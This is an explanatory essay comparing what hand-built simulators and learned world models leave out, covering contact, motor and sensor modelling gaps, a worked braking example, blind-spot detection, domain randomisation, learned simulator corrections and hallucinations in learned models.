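# Do learned world models miss different things than hand-built ones?

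## What are hand-built and learned world models, and what counts as missing something?

A world model is anything that predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the current one and an action. Engineers use world models to train robots, test driving software and forecast weather (where the action is empty), mostly because trying things out in the real world is slow, expensive or dangerous. In a hand-built simulator, such as a physics engine, traffic simulator or rule-based planner, people write down the variables, the objects and the rules of change. In a learned world model, the rules of change are the weights of a neural network trained on recorded data.

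Every world model leaves things out, whether it is hand-built or learned. People who trust a robot or a car because it did well in simulation have good reason to care whether both kinds leave out the same things, and whether someone checking a model can find what is missing.

The term "world model" has no settled definition. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. It also notes that the term now covers both a video generator that produces impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates combustion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term only for learned models. Comparing learned models with hand-built ones requires the broader sense.

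### States, actions and rollouts

The state of an environment is a complete description of it at one moment, including every object, position, velocity and property. An agent, such as a robot or a driving program, receives only observations, such as camera frames or sensor readings, which carry part of the state. It then chooses an action, such as a steering command, using a rule or network called its policy. In Zhu's definition, a policy may use the whole history of observations and actions so far, because a single camera frame is often not enough to tell what is happening.

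The central part of a world model is the transition function, T(s, a), which takes a state s and an action a and returns a probability distribution over next states. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, write it as T: S × A → Π(S), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and Π(S) the set of probability distributions over states. If the outcome is certain, one next state has probability 1.

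Many learned models work from observations instead, because nobody recorded the full state. This is a problem when two different states look the same. A closed drawer may be free to slide or held by a latch, so the same pull can have different results. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) uses this example in *Physical AI* to argue that a model must represent these hidden possibilities separately and use history and interaction to decide between them.

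In a rollout, the model predicts one step, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors carry into later steps. In a closed-loop test, the policy reacts to the simulator's output, so a small error can change the next action and everything after it. An open-loop test replays fixed actions, so it doesn't show this effect. The difference between behaviour in a simulator and in the real world is called the reality gap.

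### Inside a hand-built simulator

MuJoCo, a physics engine that robotics researchers use widely, is a good specimen because its documentation spells out the calculation. The state consists of joint positions and velocities. According to MuJoCo's *Computation* page, the engine first works out where every body is, detects which bodies touch, and then solves this equation of motion:

M·(dv/dt) + c = τ + Jᵀf

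Here v is the vector of joint velocities, M the inertia of the system, c the gravitational and rotational forces, and τ the force from motors, springs and the user. The last term contains the contact forces f, which J translates between contact points and joints. A dedicated solver finds f, which is the hard part. The engine then uses f to compute the acceleration, and a numerical integrator moves velocities and positions forward by one small time step.

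A physics engine needs someone to supply the starting state. It outputs numbers, so a driving or robot simulator adds a renderer that turns the state into camera images. A driving simulator also needs other road users. In CARLA, an open-source simulator for testing driving software, a traffic manager moves every vehicle set to autopilot. Users can also request a snapshot of any frame, and CARLA's *1st. World and client*, from the documentation for version 0.9.9, shows how to read each actor's position, velocity and acceleration from it. An interface that lets a tester read a simulator's contents as numbers provides state feedback.

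Rule-based planning models represent the world as a list of facts, without forces. Each action has conditions and effects: "open drawer" might require "hand empty" and "drawer closed", and produce "drawer open". If nobody included the fact "drawer latched", every plan will treat the drawer as unlatched. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts these symbolic models as world models because they predict what follows from an action.

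### Three families of learned model

Learned models differ mainly in what they predict. Wang and colleagues sort them into three families.

Latent dynamics models compress each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how those numbers change under an action. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber established the basic design in 2018. One network compressed the image, another predicted the next latent state, and a small controller was trained on the predictions. The later Dreamer models train their policies on sequences of predicted latent states. They split the latent state into a deterministic part and a random part so that the model can represent uncertainty. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 environments without manual tuning.

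Video generation models predict future camera images. If the predictions respond to actions, the model is a video world model. Some start from random noise and remove it step by step (diffusion), others produce an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before (autoregression), and recent systems mix the two. GameNGen, a diffusion model of the video game DOOM, runs at about 20 frames a second while a person plays. Anyone can look at the output, but a picture of a box contains no mass or friction value. Wang and colleagues call these models samplers of a distribution rather than solvers of physical evolution, because they draw a continuation that resembles the recordings without solving an equation of motion.

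Joint-embedding models predict feature vectors instead of images. An encoder turns the current observation into a vector, and a predictor estimates the vector for the next observation. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a model of this type to minimize the squared distance between the predicted vector and the encoder's vector for the actual next image. An additional penalty keeps the encoder from giving every image the same vector, which would make prediction trivial. The best-known example, V-JEPA 2, learned from over a million hours of internet video plus 62 hours of robot data. Wang and colleagues report that it needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated pixels. However, people can't read the vectors it outputs.

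Researchers have studied some kinds of world model much more than others. Of the 163 papers in Wang and colleagues' collection that build a model, 63 use diffusion, 37 use autoregression, 29 use latent dynamics, and only five use joint-embedding prediction. Another 25 build explicit three-dimensional scenes, and many of those are hard to classify as either hand-built or learned.

### Systems in between

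Engineers can film a street and fit a three-dimensional scene to the footage, then render that scene from new camera positions. If they add simulated cars and move them with ordinary vehicle equations, the scene's geometry and appearance come from data while the cars' motion comes from written rules. A puddle in the footage will look right from every angle, but it won't affect the tyres unless somebody adds that effect.

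Hand-built and learned parts can also be combined in other ways. In system identification, engineers write the equation and estimate its numbers from recordings. Zhu gives the simplest case, a linear system in which the next state is A·s + B·a plus noise. Least squares on recorded trajectories recovers the matrices A and B. RealWonder, one of the systems in Wang and colleagues' collection, instead feeds motion from a physics simulator to a diffusion model, which draws the frames. So "hand-built" and "learned" describe the parts of a system better than the whole, and when a system fails, it helps to ask whether the part that failed was written by engineers or learned from data.

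### Four ways to miss something

Zhu notes that a model only needs to reproduce the properties of reality that are relevant to its purpose. *Physical AI* gives the example of a logo on a cup, which is irrelevant to whether the cup will spill but essential if it identifies the chemical inside. Something is missing, then, if it matters to the outcome and the model does not represent it, or represents it only where it had data. Four different defects fit this definition.

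A world model can leave out a variable or object. MuJoCo lists every element of a model when it compiles the model file. The arm example in its documentation has 13 degrees of freedom, seven for the arm's joints and six for a free-floating object. If the real table holds a second object that nobody put in the file, the simulation has no coordinates for it and nothing can collide with it. A learned model has no such list to check. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) plans robot motion with a learned transition function instead of a physics engine. The learned function represents obstacles only implicitly, by predicting no motion into them. The planner has no separate collision check, so the only sign of a missing obstacle would be a predicted path through a place where the robot cannot go.

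A world model can include the relevant variables but lack the mechanism that connects them. In CARLA, a user can set precipitation to 30 and the camera images will change, but according to the weather page, weather changes "do not affect physics". The state includes rain, but no rule makes it affect the tyres. Users can adjust vehicle and wheel physics separately, as CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics* explains, but they have to think of doing so. A learned model can pick up a mechanism that nobody has named if the recordings reveal it, but passive video may not. *Physical AI* describes a predictor that learns that people usually open a drawer after reaching for it, but cannot tell how the effect of a robot's push would differ from that of its pull.

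A value in the model can be wrong. In MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, each shape has three friction numbers, for sliding, twisting and rolling, with defaults of 1, 0.005 and 0.0001. A modeler who leaves the field blank gets a sliding friction of 1, whatever the real surface is. Fitting the numbers to data does not always correct the error. Several combinations of mass and friction can produce the same recorded motion, so the fitted values may be wrong, and the model may then fail when the load changes.

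Finally, a situation can lie outside the range where a model is reliable. A learned model's training envelope is the range of situations and actions where data supports its predictions, and a coverage gap is a region where that data is thin or absent. In a coverage gap, the network still produces an output, often a hallucination, which is a fluent, plausible prediction that does not match what would really happen. Hand-written equations also have limits, but some of their failures are hard to overlook. For example, according to MuJoCo's documentation, one way of stepping its actuator filters forward diverges if the filter's time constant is shorter than the time step.

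### A braking example

A vehicle travels at v = 10 m/s on a level floor and brakes as hard as the grip allows. Friction slows it at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s², so it stops after v²/(2μg). That is 7.3 m on a dry floor with μ = 0.7 and 51 m on a wet floor with μ = 0.1.

The first example is a simulator with a single friction constant, set to 0.7. It gives 7.3 m on every floor, which is almost 44 m too short on the wet one. The defect is easy to describe: the simulator has no variable for wetness, so it uses the same value for every floor. It is also easy to locate, because somebody can open the file, find the 0.7 and ask which floor it came from.

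A learned model might be a network trained on recorded stops from 10 m/s. In 2% of the recordings the floor was wet but looked dry on camera, so nothing in the input separates those stops from the rest. Dry stops take 7.3 m and wet ones take 51 m. If training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average, which is 0.98 × 7.3 + 0.02 × 51, or about 8.2 m. No vehicle in the data stopped at 8.2 m. A tester who measures only dry floors finds the model off by 0.9 m and may well put that down to ordinary inaccuracy. The wet stops shifted the prediction, but no line of code records how often the floor was wet or why the prediction is 0.9 m too long for a dry floor.

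Predicting in small steps does not help. Suppose the network predicts only the next speed from the current speed and image, and the stopping distance comes from a rollout. A wet stop lasts seven times as long as a dry one, so it contributes seven times as many frames at each speed. Wet stops are 2% of all stops but make up 12.5% of the frames. The average friction over the frames is then 0.625, and the formula again gives 8.2 m.

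| Model | Prediction on a dry floor | Prediction on a wet floor that looks dry |
|---|---|---|
| True stopping distance, for comparison | 7.3 m | 51 m |
| Simulator with one friction constant | 7.3 m | 7.3 m |
| Learned model that predicts the average | 8.2 m | 8.2 m |
| Learned model that samples whole stops | 7.3 m in 98% of rollouts, 51 m in 2% | 7.3 m in 98% of rollouts, 51 m in 2% |

A model that samples outcomes does better. If it has learned the data well and draws each stop as a whole, 2% of its rollouts end at 51 m. A tester still has to draw enough rollouts to see one, since the chance of seeing no long stop is 67% with 20 rollouts and under 2% with 200. The 2% rate is right across many floors but wrong for any particular floor, because a wet floor produces the long stop every time.

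The sampler must also keep the same draw for the whole stop. If it picks "wet" or "dry" again at every frame, the floor changes back and forth during the stop, the draws mostly average out, and most rollouts end near 8 m. A 51 m stop would need about a hundred "wet" draws in a row at ten frames a second, which will not happen. *Physical AI* makes the general point about averaging with a different contact problem, in which the mean of sticking and sliding is a behaviour no real contact can produce.

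A little experience can supply the missing information about the floor. A light tap on the brakes a few metres earlier would reveal the friction that the camera cannot. Yan and colleagues study this remedy in small visual environments where the current image doesn't show the rules of movement. They give a trained model a set of observed transitions (image, action, next image) from the same environment, without changing its weights. In an environment with keys and doors, the gain in prediction accuracy from 256 such transitions was 75.7 percentage points larger at the highest training budget than at the lowest. However, the transitions all came from an environment whose rules stayed fixed throughout the task. If a vehicle taps its brakes on dry concrete and meets a wet patch ten metres later, the tap will not have revealed the friction of the wet patch.

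## What do hand-built simulators leave out?

The rules of a hand-built simulator can change only the variables its designers listed before the first run. If they didn't list water, the floor will never have a wet patch, no matter how many times a tester runs the simulator.

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of how robot behaviour carries over from simulation to hardware, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe simulator building as a series of decisions about "what to model and what to leave out". They consider an exact copy of reality neither achievable nor necessary. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, add that every extra variable needs a value and a check. But to choose well, designers have to know in advance what people will use the simulator for. A simulator for carrying closed bottles across a room doesn't need to model viscosity,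 but if someone later uses it to test pouring, water and honey will pour the same way.

When a hand-built simulator omits a variable, it behaves as if that variable had one fixed value, usually a convenient one, such as no wind, a full battery or an unlatched drawer.

### The qualification problem

AI researchers met this difficulty decades ago, when they tried to write common sense down as logic. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, used the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Anyone can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. Nobody can list every condition that an action needs to succeed, and this is called the qualification problem.

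McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is to assume that things are as expected unless the stated facts imply otherwise. The boat works unless the facts include a broken oar. Thielscher showed in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* that simply assuming as few obstacles as possible gives wrong answers, because it ignores what causes what. Suppose someone latches a drawer and a robot then pulls it. The sensible conclusion is that the latch holds and the pull fails, which is one obstacle. But a theory that only counts obstacles equally allows the conclusion that the latching failed for some unknown reason and the drawer opened, since that is also one obstacle.

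A physics engine relies on a similar assumption, that nothing unusual is present, but the assumption is harder to revise. In logic, adding the sentence "the oar is broken" changes the conclusion, whereas in a physics engine, "the glue has set" has no effect until someone writes a variable for the glue and a rule for how it holds. Aljalbout and colleagues give six steps for moving a policy from simulation to a real robot. The first is to design a simulation that represents all the relevant variables. If McCarthy was right about the rowboat, nobody can complete that step by thought alone.

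### The usual gaps in robot simulators

Many of the recurring omissions in hand-built simulators concern contact. Real surfaces deform under pressure, their friction changes with sliding speed, and a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To run fast, simulators use single contact points, simplified friction laws or springs with dampers. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, these simplifications can produce unstable grasps and internal forces that don't exist in reality.

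Small errors in position can also cause large errors in force. *Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a MuJoCo model of the Unitree G1, a 29-joint humanoid robot. The model's contacts are soft, so a standing robot's feet have to sink slightly into the floor before the floor pushes back hard enough to support it. Raising the robot by 2 mm cut the contact force roughly in half, and tilting it by two degrees changed the supporting moment by about 45%. An engineer could therefore copy the position of a real foot exactly and still get the wrong force.

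Soft objects and fluids are harder still. Most robot simulators assume rigid bodies, although real robot links bend and vibrate, and real joints have some play. Engineers can simulate soft materials and liquids. In one of Thorpe and colleagues' simulated scenes, a robot pours liquids of different viscosity with the same motion, and the flow rate, the spillage and the amount left in the glass all change. But soft-body models also simplify, commonly by assuming that a material responds equally in every direction. In *MoSA*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) treat departures from that assumption as the main remaining error once the simple model is well calibrated, and train a network to supply the missing stresses.

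In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, while real motors lag, have dead zones and drive gears with play in them. The manufacturer's firmware may also filter the commands, and vendors usually restrict access to it, so the simulator's designer usually can't tell what it does. The power electronics add a delay of hundreds of microseconds and cap the current. Torque also scales with the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely include any of these effects, so a robot working near its limits may get less torque than it had in simulation.

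Many simulated cameras are ideal pinholes, with no lens flare or rolling-shutter distortion during motion. Many simulators also add noise by drawing each error independently from a bell curve of fixed width. Real errors depend on distance, motion, temperature and surface, and successive errors resemble each other. If 100 distance readings have independent errors of about 1 cm each, their average is off by about 1 mm. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7 mm. A policy that learned to trust averages when errors were independent can become overconfident when they are correlated.

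Somebody also has to model every object in the simulator, including the robot. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues took their robot's weight distribution from its design files. They expected errors of up to 20% because the files left out cabling and electronics. For collisions, they reduced the robot to 41 simple shapes such as boxes, cylinders and spheres.

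Scanning a real room saves some of this work. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes RialTo, which turns scans into simulated scenes with moving parts and trains robots in them. Across eight manipulation tasks, this raised robustness by more than 67 percentage points over a policy that only imitated demonstrations. But a scan mostly captures shape and movable parts. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that you can't tell from a reconstructed fan that switching it on pushes nearby objects.

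Hand-built simulators model people less accurately than anything else. They usually give them preset motions and a few basic reactions, much like the scripted traffic in driving simulators. Unless someone models wear, a simulated robot's gears also don't loosen over time as a real robot's do.

### What one robot's motor model was missing

Hwangbo and colleagues found out how much a motor model can matter when they worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Each of its 12 joints contains a spring. Standard equations described the robot's rigid links well but left out what happens between a command and the resulting force, including delays in several layers of hardware and software, the low-level controllers, and the give and damping in the joints.

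The researchers trained walking policies in simulation with three motor models:

- The ideal model delivered any torque instantly.
- The analytic model ran the motor's actual controller code, with delay, damping and friction values that the researchers tuned by hand for more than a week.
- The learned model was a small neural network. It took a joint's position error and velocity at the current moment and at 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, and predicted the torque.

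Collecting over a million samples for the network took less than four minutes, because 12 identical motors each provided 400 readings a second.

With policies trained using the ideal or analytic model, the real robot fell before completing one step. Its legs shook violently, which the researchers attributed to delays. The policy trained with the network made the robot walk. Other policies trained with the network beat the robot's speed record by 25% and got it up after falls. On held-out data, the average torque error was 0.74 newton-metres for the network and 3.55 for the ideal model. On motions from the finished walking policies, the errors rose to 0.97 for the network and 5.74 for the ideal model.

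The analytic model already included several delays, but their hand-tuned values could not capture well how the joint's response time varies with the size of the movement. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* cites this work in arguing that "the hardest errors are structural", meaning that they lie in the form of the equations, so better parameter values can't fix them.

Still, the researchers had to know which part of the simulator the network should model. They suspected the motors, and ANYmal's joints can measure torque. If the main error had been in how the simulator modeled the floor, a better motor model would not have fixed it. The network also models each motor independently, which Hwangbo and colleagues warn may not work for hydraulic robots whose joints share a pressure supply.

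### Blind spots

Some simulator defects are obvious because a robot trained in the simulator falls over immediately, but other omissions matter only in rare situations. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. An agent trained there will drive on confidently when an ambulance approaches, because its representation doesn't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without.

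Their definition starts from the fact that many real states can map to one simulator state. Let π_sim(s_sim) be the action the agent has learned for simulator state s_sim, and let A(s_real, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in real state s_real and 0 if it is acceptable. Then s_sim is a blind spot if

A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one real state s_real that maps to s_sim.

A blind spot depends on the policy as well as the simulator. Representing red and blue vans identically creates no blind spot if the same action suits both. But an ambulance can require a different action from a van, and if the simulator represents them identically, the policy can't learn to distinguish them through more training there.

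To find blind spots, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use an oracle, such as a human expert who can see the real state. The oracle either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and corrects it, and each judgement becomes a label on a simulator state. One "unacceptable" label is enough to prove a blind spot, but a state with a hundred "acceptable" labels may still be one, because the ambulance may not have come by yet. Demonstrations add another source of error, since the expert may choose a different action from the agent's when both are acceptable. The method therefore estimates how unreliable the labels are, works out the most likely true label for each state, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabelled states. When the classifier flags a state, the agent asks for help.

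The researchers tested this on two small video games with a simulated oracle. In a version of *Flappy Bird*, flying high near copper pipes carried a heavy penalty, but the agent couldn't tell copper pipes from steel ones. With a lenient oracle, which objected only to serious mistakes, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored about 13. An agent that had learned from corrections scored −125 and asked for help 14% of the time. An agent that had learned from one form of demonstration scored −373, worse than the agent that never asked for help. The expert flew low near copper pipes and so never entered the dangerous states. The agent marked the early part of the flight as safe and then flew high.

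This method works only if the oracle encounters the missing feature in the real world at least once and the feature correlates with something the agent can already observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. An unlisted variable may not meet these conditions. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) also estimates what the agent assumes about the missing feature. For example, an agent that can't see colour may be acting as though everything were green. But careless behaviour can look like a blind spot. When 30% of an agent's actions were noise, a version of the method that did not account for it gave confused estimates.

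### Why randomising the list doesn't lengthen it

Engineers have long known that their parameter values are uncertain, and they most often handle this with domain randomisation. They train a policy in thousands of simulator variants with different masses, friction values, delays, textures and lighting. Each variant has a transition function T_ξ, where ξ is the vector of listed parameters. They train the policy π to maximise the average of J(ξ, π), the total reward in variant ξ, over a chosen distribution p(ξ). Some versions widen p automatically as the policy improves. Randomisation has contributed to robot hands that manipulate a Rubik's Cube and drones that race at champion level.

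Widening p changes how often each listed value comes up, but not the form of T. Suppose engineers draw the braking vehicle's friction coefficient between 0.1 and 0.7 for each run and keep it fixed throughout the run. The policy can learn to tap the brakes to estimate friction before choosing its braking point, and this will succeed in every simulated run. In the real world, the vehicle taps its brakes on dry concrete at 10 m/s, infers a coefficient of 0.7 and starts braking 8 m before a wall. If the floor turns wet after 3 m of braking and the coefficient drops to 0.1, the vehicle hits the wall at 7 m/s. The policy learned to rely on a single tap because randomisation covered only floors with uniform friction.

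Randomizing a simulator can still help with things nobody chose to vary, if they resemble something that was varied. Random pushes, for example, may prepare a walking robot for wind. Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies on 30 simulated versions of the ANYmal robot that differed in link masses, centres of mass and joint positions. Over the next three months, the policies kept working when the real robot gained about 2 kg and a new drive with a spring three times stiffer, although the 30 versions did not vary the springs. But varying mass and friction would not prepare a robot for glued blocks, because no value of either makes one block hang from the block above it.

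Wide randomisation ranges also tend to make a policy cautious, because it must cope with every variant. *World Translation* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two standard methods: randomisation reduces performance somewhat, while system identification, which fits the listed parameters to recordings, cannot represent effects outside its predefined structure.

### Learned corrections to physics engines

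A third option is to keep the physics engine and learn only its error. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish corrections to a simulator's output, the predicted state, from corrections to its input, the action. *ASAP* (2025) takes the second route for a humanoid robot. Its simulator computes

s_(t+1) = f_sim(s_t, a_t + Δa_t),

where a_t is the action that the real robot took and a network chooses the correction Δa_t so that the simulated motion follows the recorded one. Policies then train in the corrected simulator.

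Fey and colleagues' *Contact-UAN* applies the same idea using only the robot's onboard sensors. ASAP needed a motion-capture system, and ANYmal's motor network needed torque measurements that many humanoids can't supply. The researchers recorded 6.5 minutes of walking, replayed the motor commands in the simulator for about half a second at a time, and trained a small network to adjust the commands until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. They also had to get the starting contact forces right, or the network would learn to correct errors in those forces instead of errors in the motor model. In tests between two simulators, this raised the share of robots still upright after 20 seconds from 49.8% to 96.7%.

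The correction carried over from walking to running, where it reduced the error in total commanded torque by 69%. Policies trained with it used 20% less torque when running on the real robot and tracked a commanded force with 43% less error. Some of these gains may come from less cautious policies rather than a more accurate simulated motor, because the comparison policies were trained with randomised robot parameters and the corrected ones were not.

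This correction can't track motor temperature, because it receives only each joint's position error and velocity over the last 60 milliseconds, and temperature changes far more slowly than that. Fey and colleagues name temperature as an effect they don't capture. When they commanded a speed of 3 m/s, the uncorrected policy triggered the motors' overheating protection within seconds, while the corrected one ran at 3.13 m/s. Neither simulator modeled heat, so the corrected policy presumably kept the motors cooler by using less torque.

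Adjusting motor commands also can't make two blocks stick together. *EMPIRIC* has a language-model agent, Claude Opus 5, write the missing mechanism as code on top of a physics engine. The agent experiments, replays its recorded actions in the simulator and compares the outcomes. If no parameter values explain an effect, it adds a mechanism. For example, two glued blocks may separate in one lift and hold in another, even though they looked identical before each. The agent can add a hidden variable for how long the blocks have touched and a rule that bonds them after a certain time. This splits one simulator state into two, as the ambulance example required.

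Liang and colleagues tested the agent five times on each of five simulated tasks, which involved dominoes, glue, balloons, heated water and fans. It solved all 25 runs. The same language model solved 14 when it had the physics engine but no procedure for extending it, and 16 when it wrote its own simulator from scratch. On a real robot, the agent learned from two gusts of a fan and predicted that a domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 cm. In the single recorded test, the domino slid 9.9 cm.

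The researchers still gave the agent the geometry of each scene and a fixed set of object features, and it cannot learn to extract new features from camera images. It also revises its model after a prediction fails, so the model leaves out any mechanism that never shows up in its experiments. That is a problem when a failure is permanent. In the balloon task, the agent releases balloons tied to a box so that they lift it to a target height. It can't undo a release, and if the box rises too far, a balloon can burst on the ceiling. The full system solved all five balloon runs by allowing for its earlier prediction errors. Without its explicit treatment of uncertainty, it solved three, and in one of these runs it relied on a simulation that predicted 15 mm of clearance even though earlier overshoots had been larger.

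## What do learned world models leave out?

A learned world model doesn't need a list of variables, but it can learn only from its recordings. Training does little or nothing to make its predictions accurate for actions that nobody tried in the recordings, causes that no sensor registered, or objects that filled only a few pixels.

### Actions nobody tried

Training usually estimates p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a. The actions in the training recordings came from a behaviour policy, such as a human driver or a trained robot. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that the estimate is reliable only for the observation-action pairs this policy produced. A policy under test may choose other actions, a mismatch they call the action-coverage gap.

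A learned world model can be wrong about actions missing from its training data. If every recorded driver brakes before a wall, no example shows a car accelerating towards it, so a network that predicts accelerating will cause a crash and one that predicts a gentle stop can fit the data equally well. Recording more drivers doesn't help if they all brake too. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves more generally that two environments can produce identical data and still differ in what an untried action does.

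Networks often respond to such data by ignoring the action. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show how this happens. If the behaviour policy almost always does the same thing in a given state, a model can fit the data well by predicting

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da,

which averages the true outcomes over the actions that the behaviour policy π takes in state s. The commanded action has dropped out. Some of their test models learned from recordings of Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a target. Agents far from the block nearly always moved towards it. The models then did poorly on a task that required avoiding the block, although every position and every movement in the new task also occurred in the training data. When the researchers held the state fixed and changed only the action, the predictions changed least in the regions where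 the expert's goal had dictated its behaviour.

*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a dataset limits what a model can learn about actions. The paper measures how much a model's prediction improves when it receives the action. It proves that, on the data's own states and actions, this improvement can't exceed the conditional mutual information I(A; S′ | S), however large the network is. This is the information that the action carries about the next state when the current state is already known. If going left and going right lead to different places, an agent that picks each half the time generates 1 bit per step, while an expert that goes left 99% of the time generates 0.08 bits.

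In a simulated manipulation task, Bateman and colleagues had an algorithm seek out actions whose consequences the existing data explained poorly. After training on 3,000 expert demonstrations and 500 of these episodes, the model predicted a gripper that followed commands as well as it did after training on 300,000 expert episodes. More expert data therefore also reduced the problem, presumably because even experts vary a little, but it took about 85 times as many episodes.

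A world model can produce realistic images without reliably following commands. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving models, Vista and Epona. Vista scored slightly better on visual realism, but it carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of its rollouts, against 54% for Epona. Guessing would give 12.5%. We can't tell from one pair of models how often realism and command-following diverge.

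### Causes no sensor recorded

Data that covers every action can still mislead a model if the drivers acted on information the data leaves out. In the braking example, a model that sampled whole stops predicted 51 m stops at the right rate, 2%, even though the wet floors looked dry. If the recorded drivers had instead felt the slick floor through the steering wheel and braked gently on it, every hard stop in the data would have happened on a dry floor and taken 7.3 m. The model would learn that hard braking always stops the vehicle in 7.3 m, and its rollouts would never include a hard stop of 51 m. A policy that sees only the camera image and always brakes hard would still need 51 m about once in every fifty stops.

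The model has correctly learned what followed hard braking in the data. A planner needs a different quantity, P(o′ | o, do(a)), the probability of o′ if somebody sets the action to a, whatever the drivers would have done. Yu lists three conditions under which the two are equal:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that the action would produce if somebody imposed it.
- Positivity: every action under consideration had some chance of occurring in the data.
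- Conditional exchangeability: given the model's inputs, the choice of action carries no further information about what each action would lead to.

The drivers who feel the floor violate the last condition. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), a paper on planning with video models, assumes that conditions like these hold. That is a strong assumption for robot data because, as the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes, a skilled demonstrator chooses actions that already suit the scene.

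Cameras also miss some causes, because they show where a hand is but not how hard it presses. *Dexterous Tactile World Model* (2026) trained two networks on video of hands at work, giving one of them zeros in place of the readings from touch sensors. That network underestimated how far the hands moved by 23%, against 9% for the network with touch. The two had the same architecture, size and training, so the difference must come from the missing readings.

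In *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), vision-only models sometimes made objects vanish or teleport during contact. Adding fingertip sensors raised success by up to 35% in tasks such as pushing, wiping and stacking. The two kinds of model did about equally well at simply reaching towards something.

Even speed is hard to get from images, because a single frame doesn't contain it. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) recovered positions from trained models with errors of 0–7% in most conditions, but velocities with errors of 3–22%. Models trained on the simulator's true state did much better on velocity than models trained on pixels.

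### Small and rare objects

An object can be fully visible in the data and still have little effect on the training loss. The pixel loss in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which is typical, averages the error over all positions in the image. In a frame of 224 × 224 pixels, a ball 10 pixels across covers 0.2% of the area, so it contributes at most a small share of the average. If the ball appears in one frame in a thousand, it makes up two in a million of the dataset's pixels. Predicting the wallpaper more sharply may then reduce the loss more than tracking the ball would, even if the robot's success depends on the ball.

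*Contrastive World Models* (2026) tests this explanation by removing the pixel loss. Its model instead learns to match its internal state to features of future observations. In small experiments, it did about as well as Dreamer in plain scenes and substantially better in scenes with moving distractions or natural video in the background.

Errors in small objects can also disappear by the end of a rollout. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) describes a model that predicted a robot carrying an object to a basket. The object was missing from steps 28 to 40 of a 64-step rollout and reappeared only in the basket. A tester who compared only the last frames would have missed the error, because the object was in the right place by then.

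### Three types of hallucination

The most systematic study of these failures so far is Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026). To find where hallucinations occur, they needed full control of the training data and a way to check each prediction. So they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recorded episodes (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, ranging from robot manipulation and walking to mazes and Atari games. Each task has a running simulator, so they can check a model's predictions against what would have happened.

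Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten. The model follows the design of the recent Dreamer 4. Its encoder and dynamics network produce latent states, as in earlier Dreamer models, and a decoder turns these into images. Hansen and Wang found a different type of hallucination at each stage.

A perceptual hallucination happens before the model predicts anything. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, the encoder and decoder can put the agent and the goal in the right places but reproduce the walls of a maze seen in training. The dynamics network then works from the wrong walls, and so does any plan that relies on it.

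In an action-ignoring hallucination, the predicted future barely depends on the action. The researchers detect this by shuffling the actions among examples and measuring how much the prediction error grows. If the error grows by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.

A scene-diverging hallucination is a physically impossible prediction that develops over a longer rollout. In Pong, for example, the ball can jump back into play after a player scores. These hallucinations happen most often in states that are rare in the data.

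The perceptual failures were large. Hansen and Wang measured image accuracy in decibels, where each 10 dB increase means a tenfold drop in mean squared error. The encoder and decoder scored 38.3 dB on ten familiar tasks and 17.3 dB on the ten new ones, a more than hundredfold increase in error. Off-the-shelf encoders trained on far larger datasets showed almost no drop, and the best scored 36.6 dB on the new tasks. After further training that included the new tasks, Hansen and Wang's model reached 38.0 dB.

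Some of the improvement required no new data. The 20 tasks with the most frames made up 26% of the training set, and the 20 with the fewest made up 0.7%. When the researchers sampled every task equally often during extra training, rollouts became 0.88 dB more accurate on average and responded more strongly to actions.

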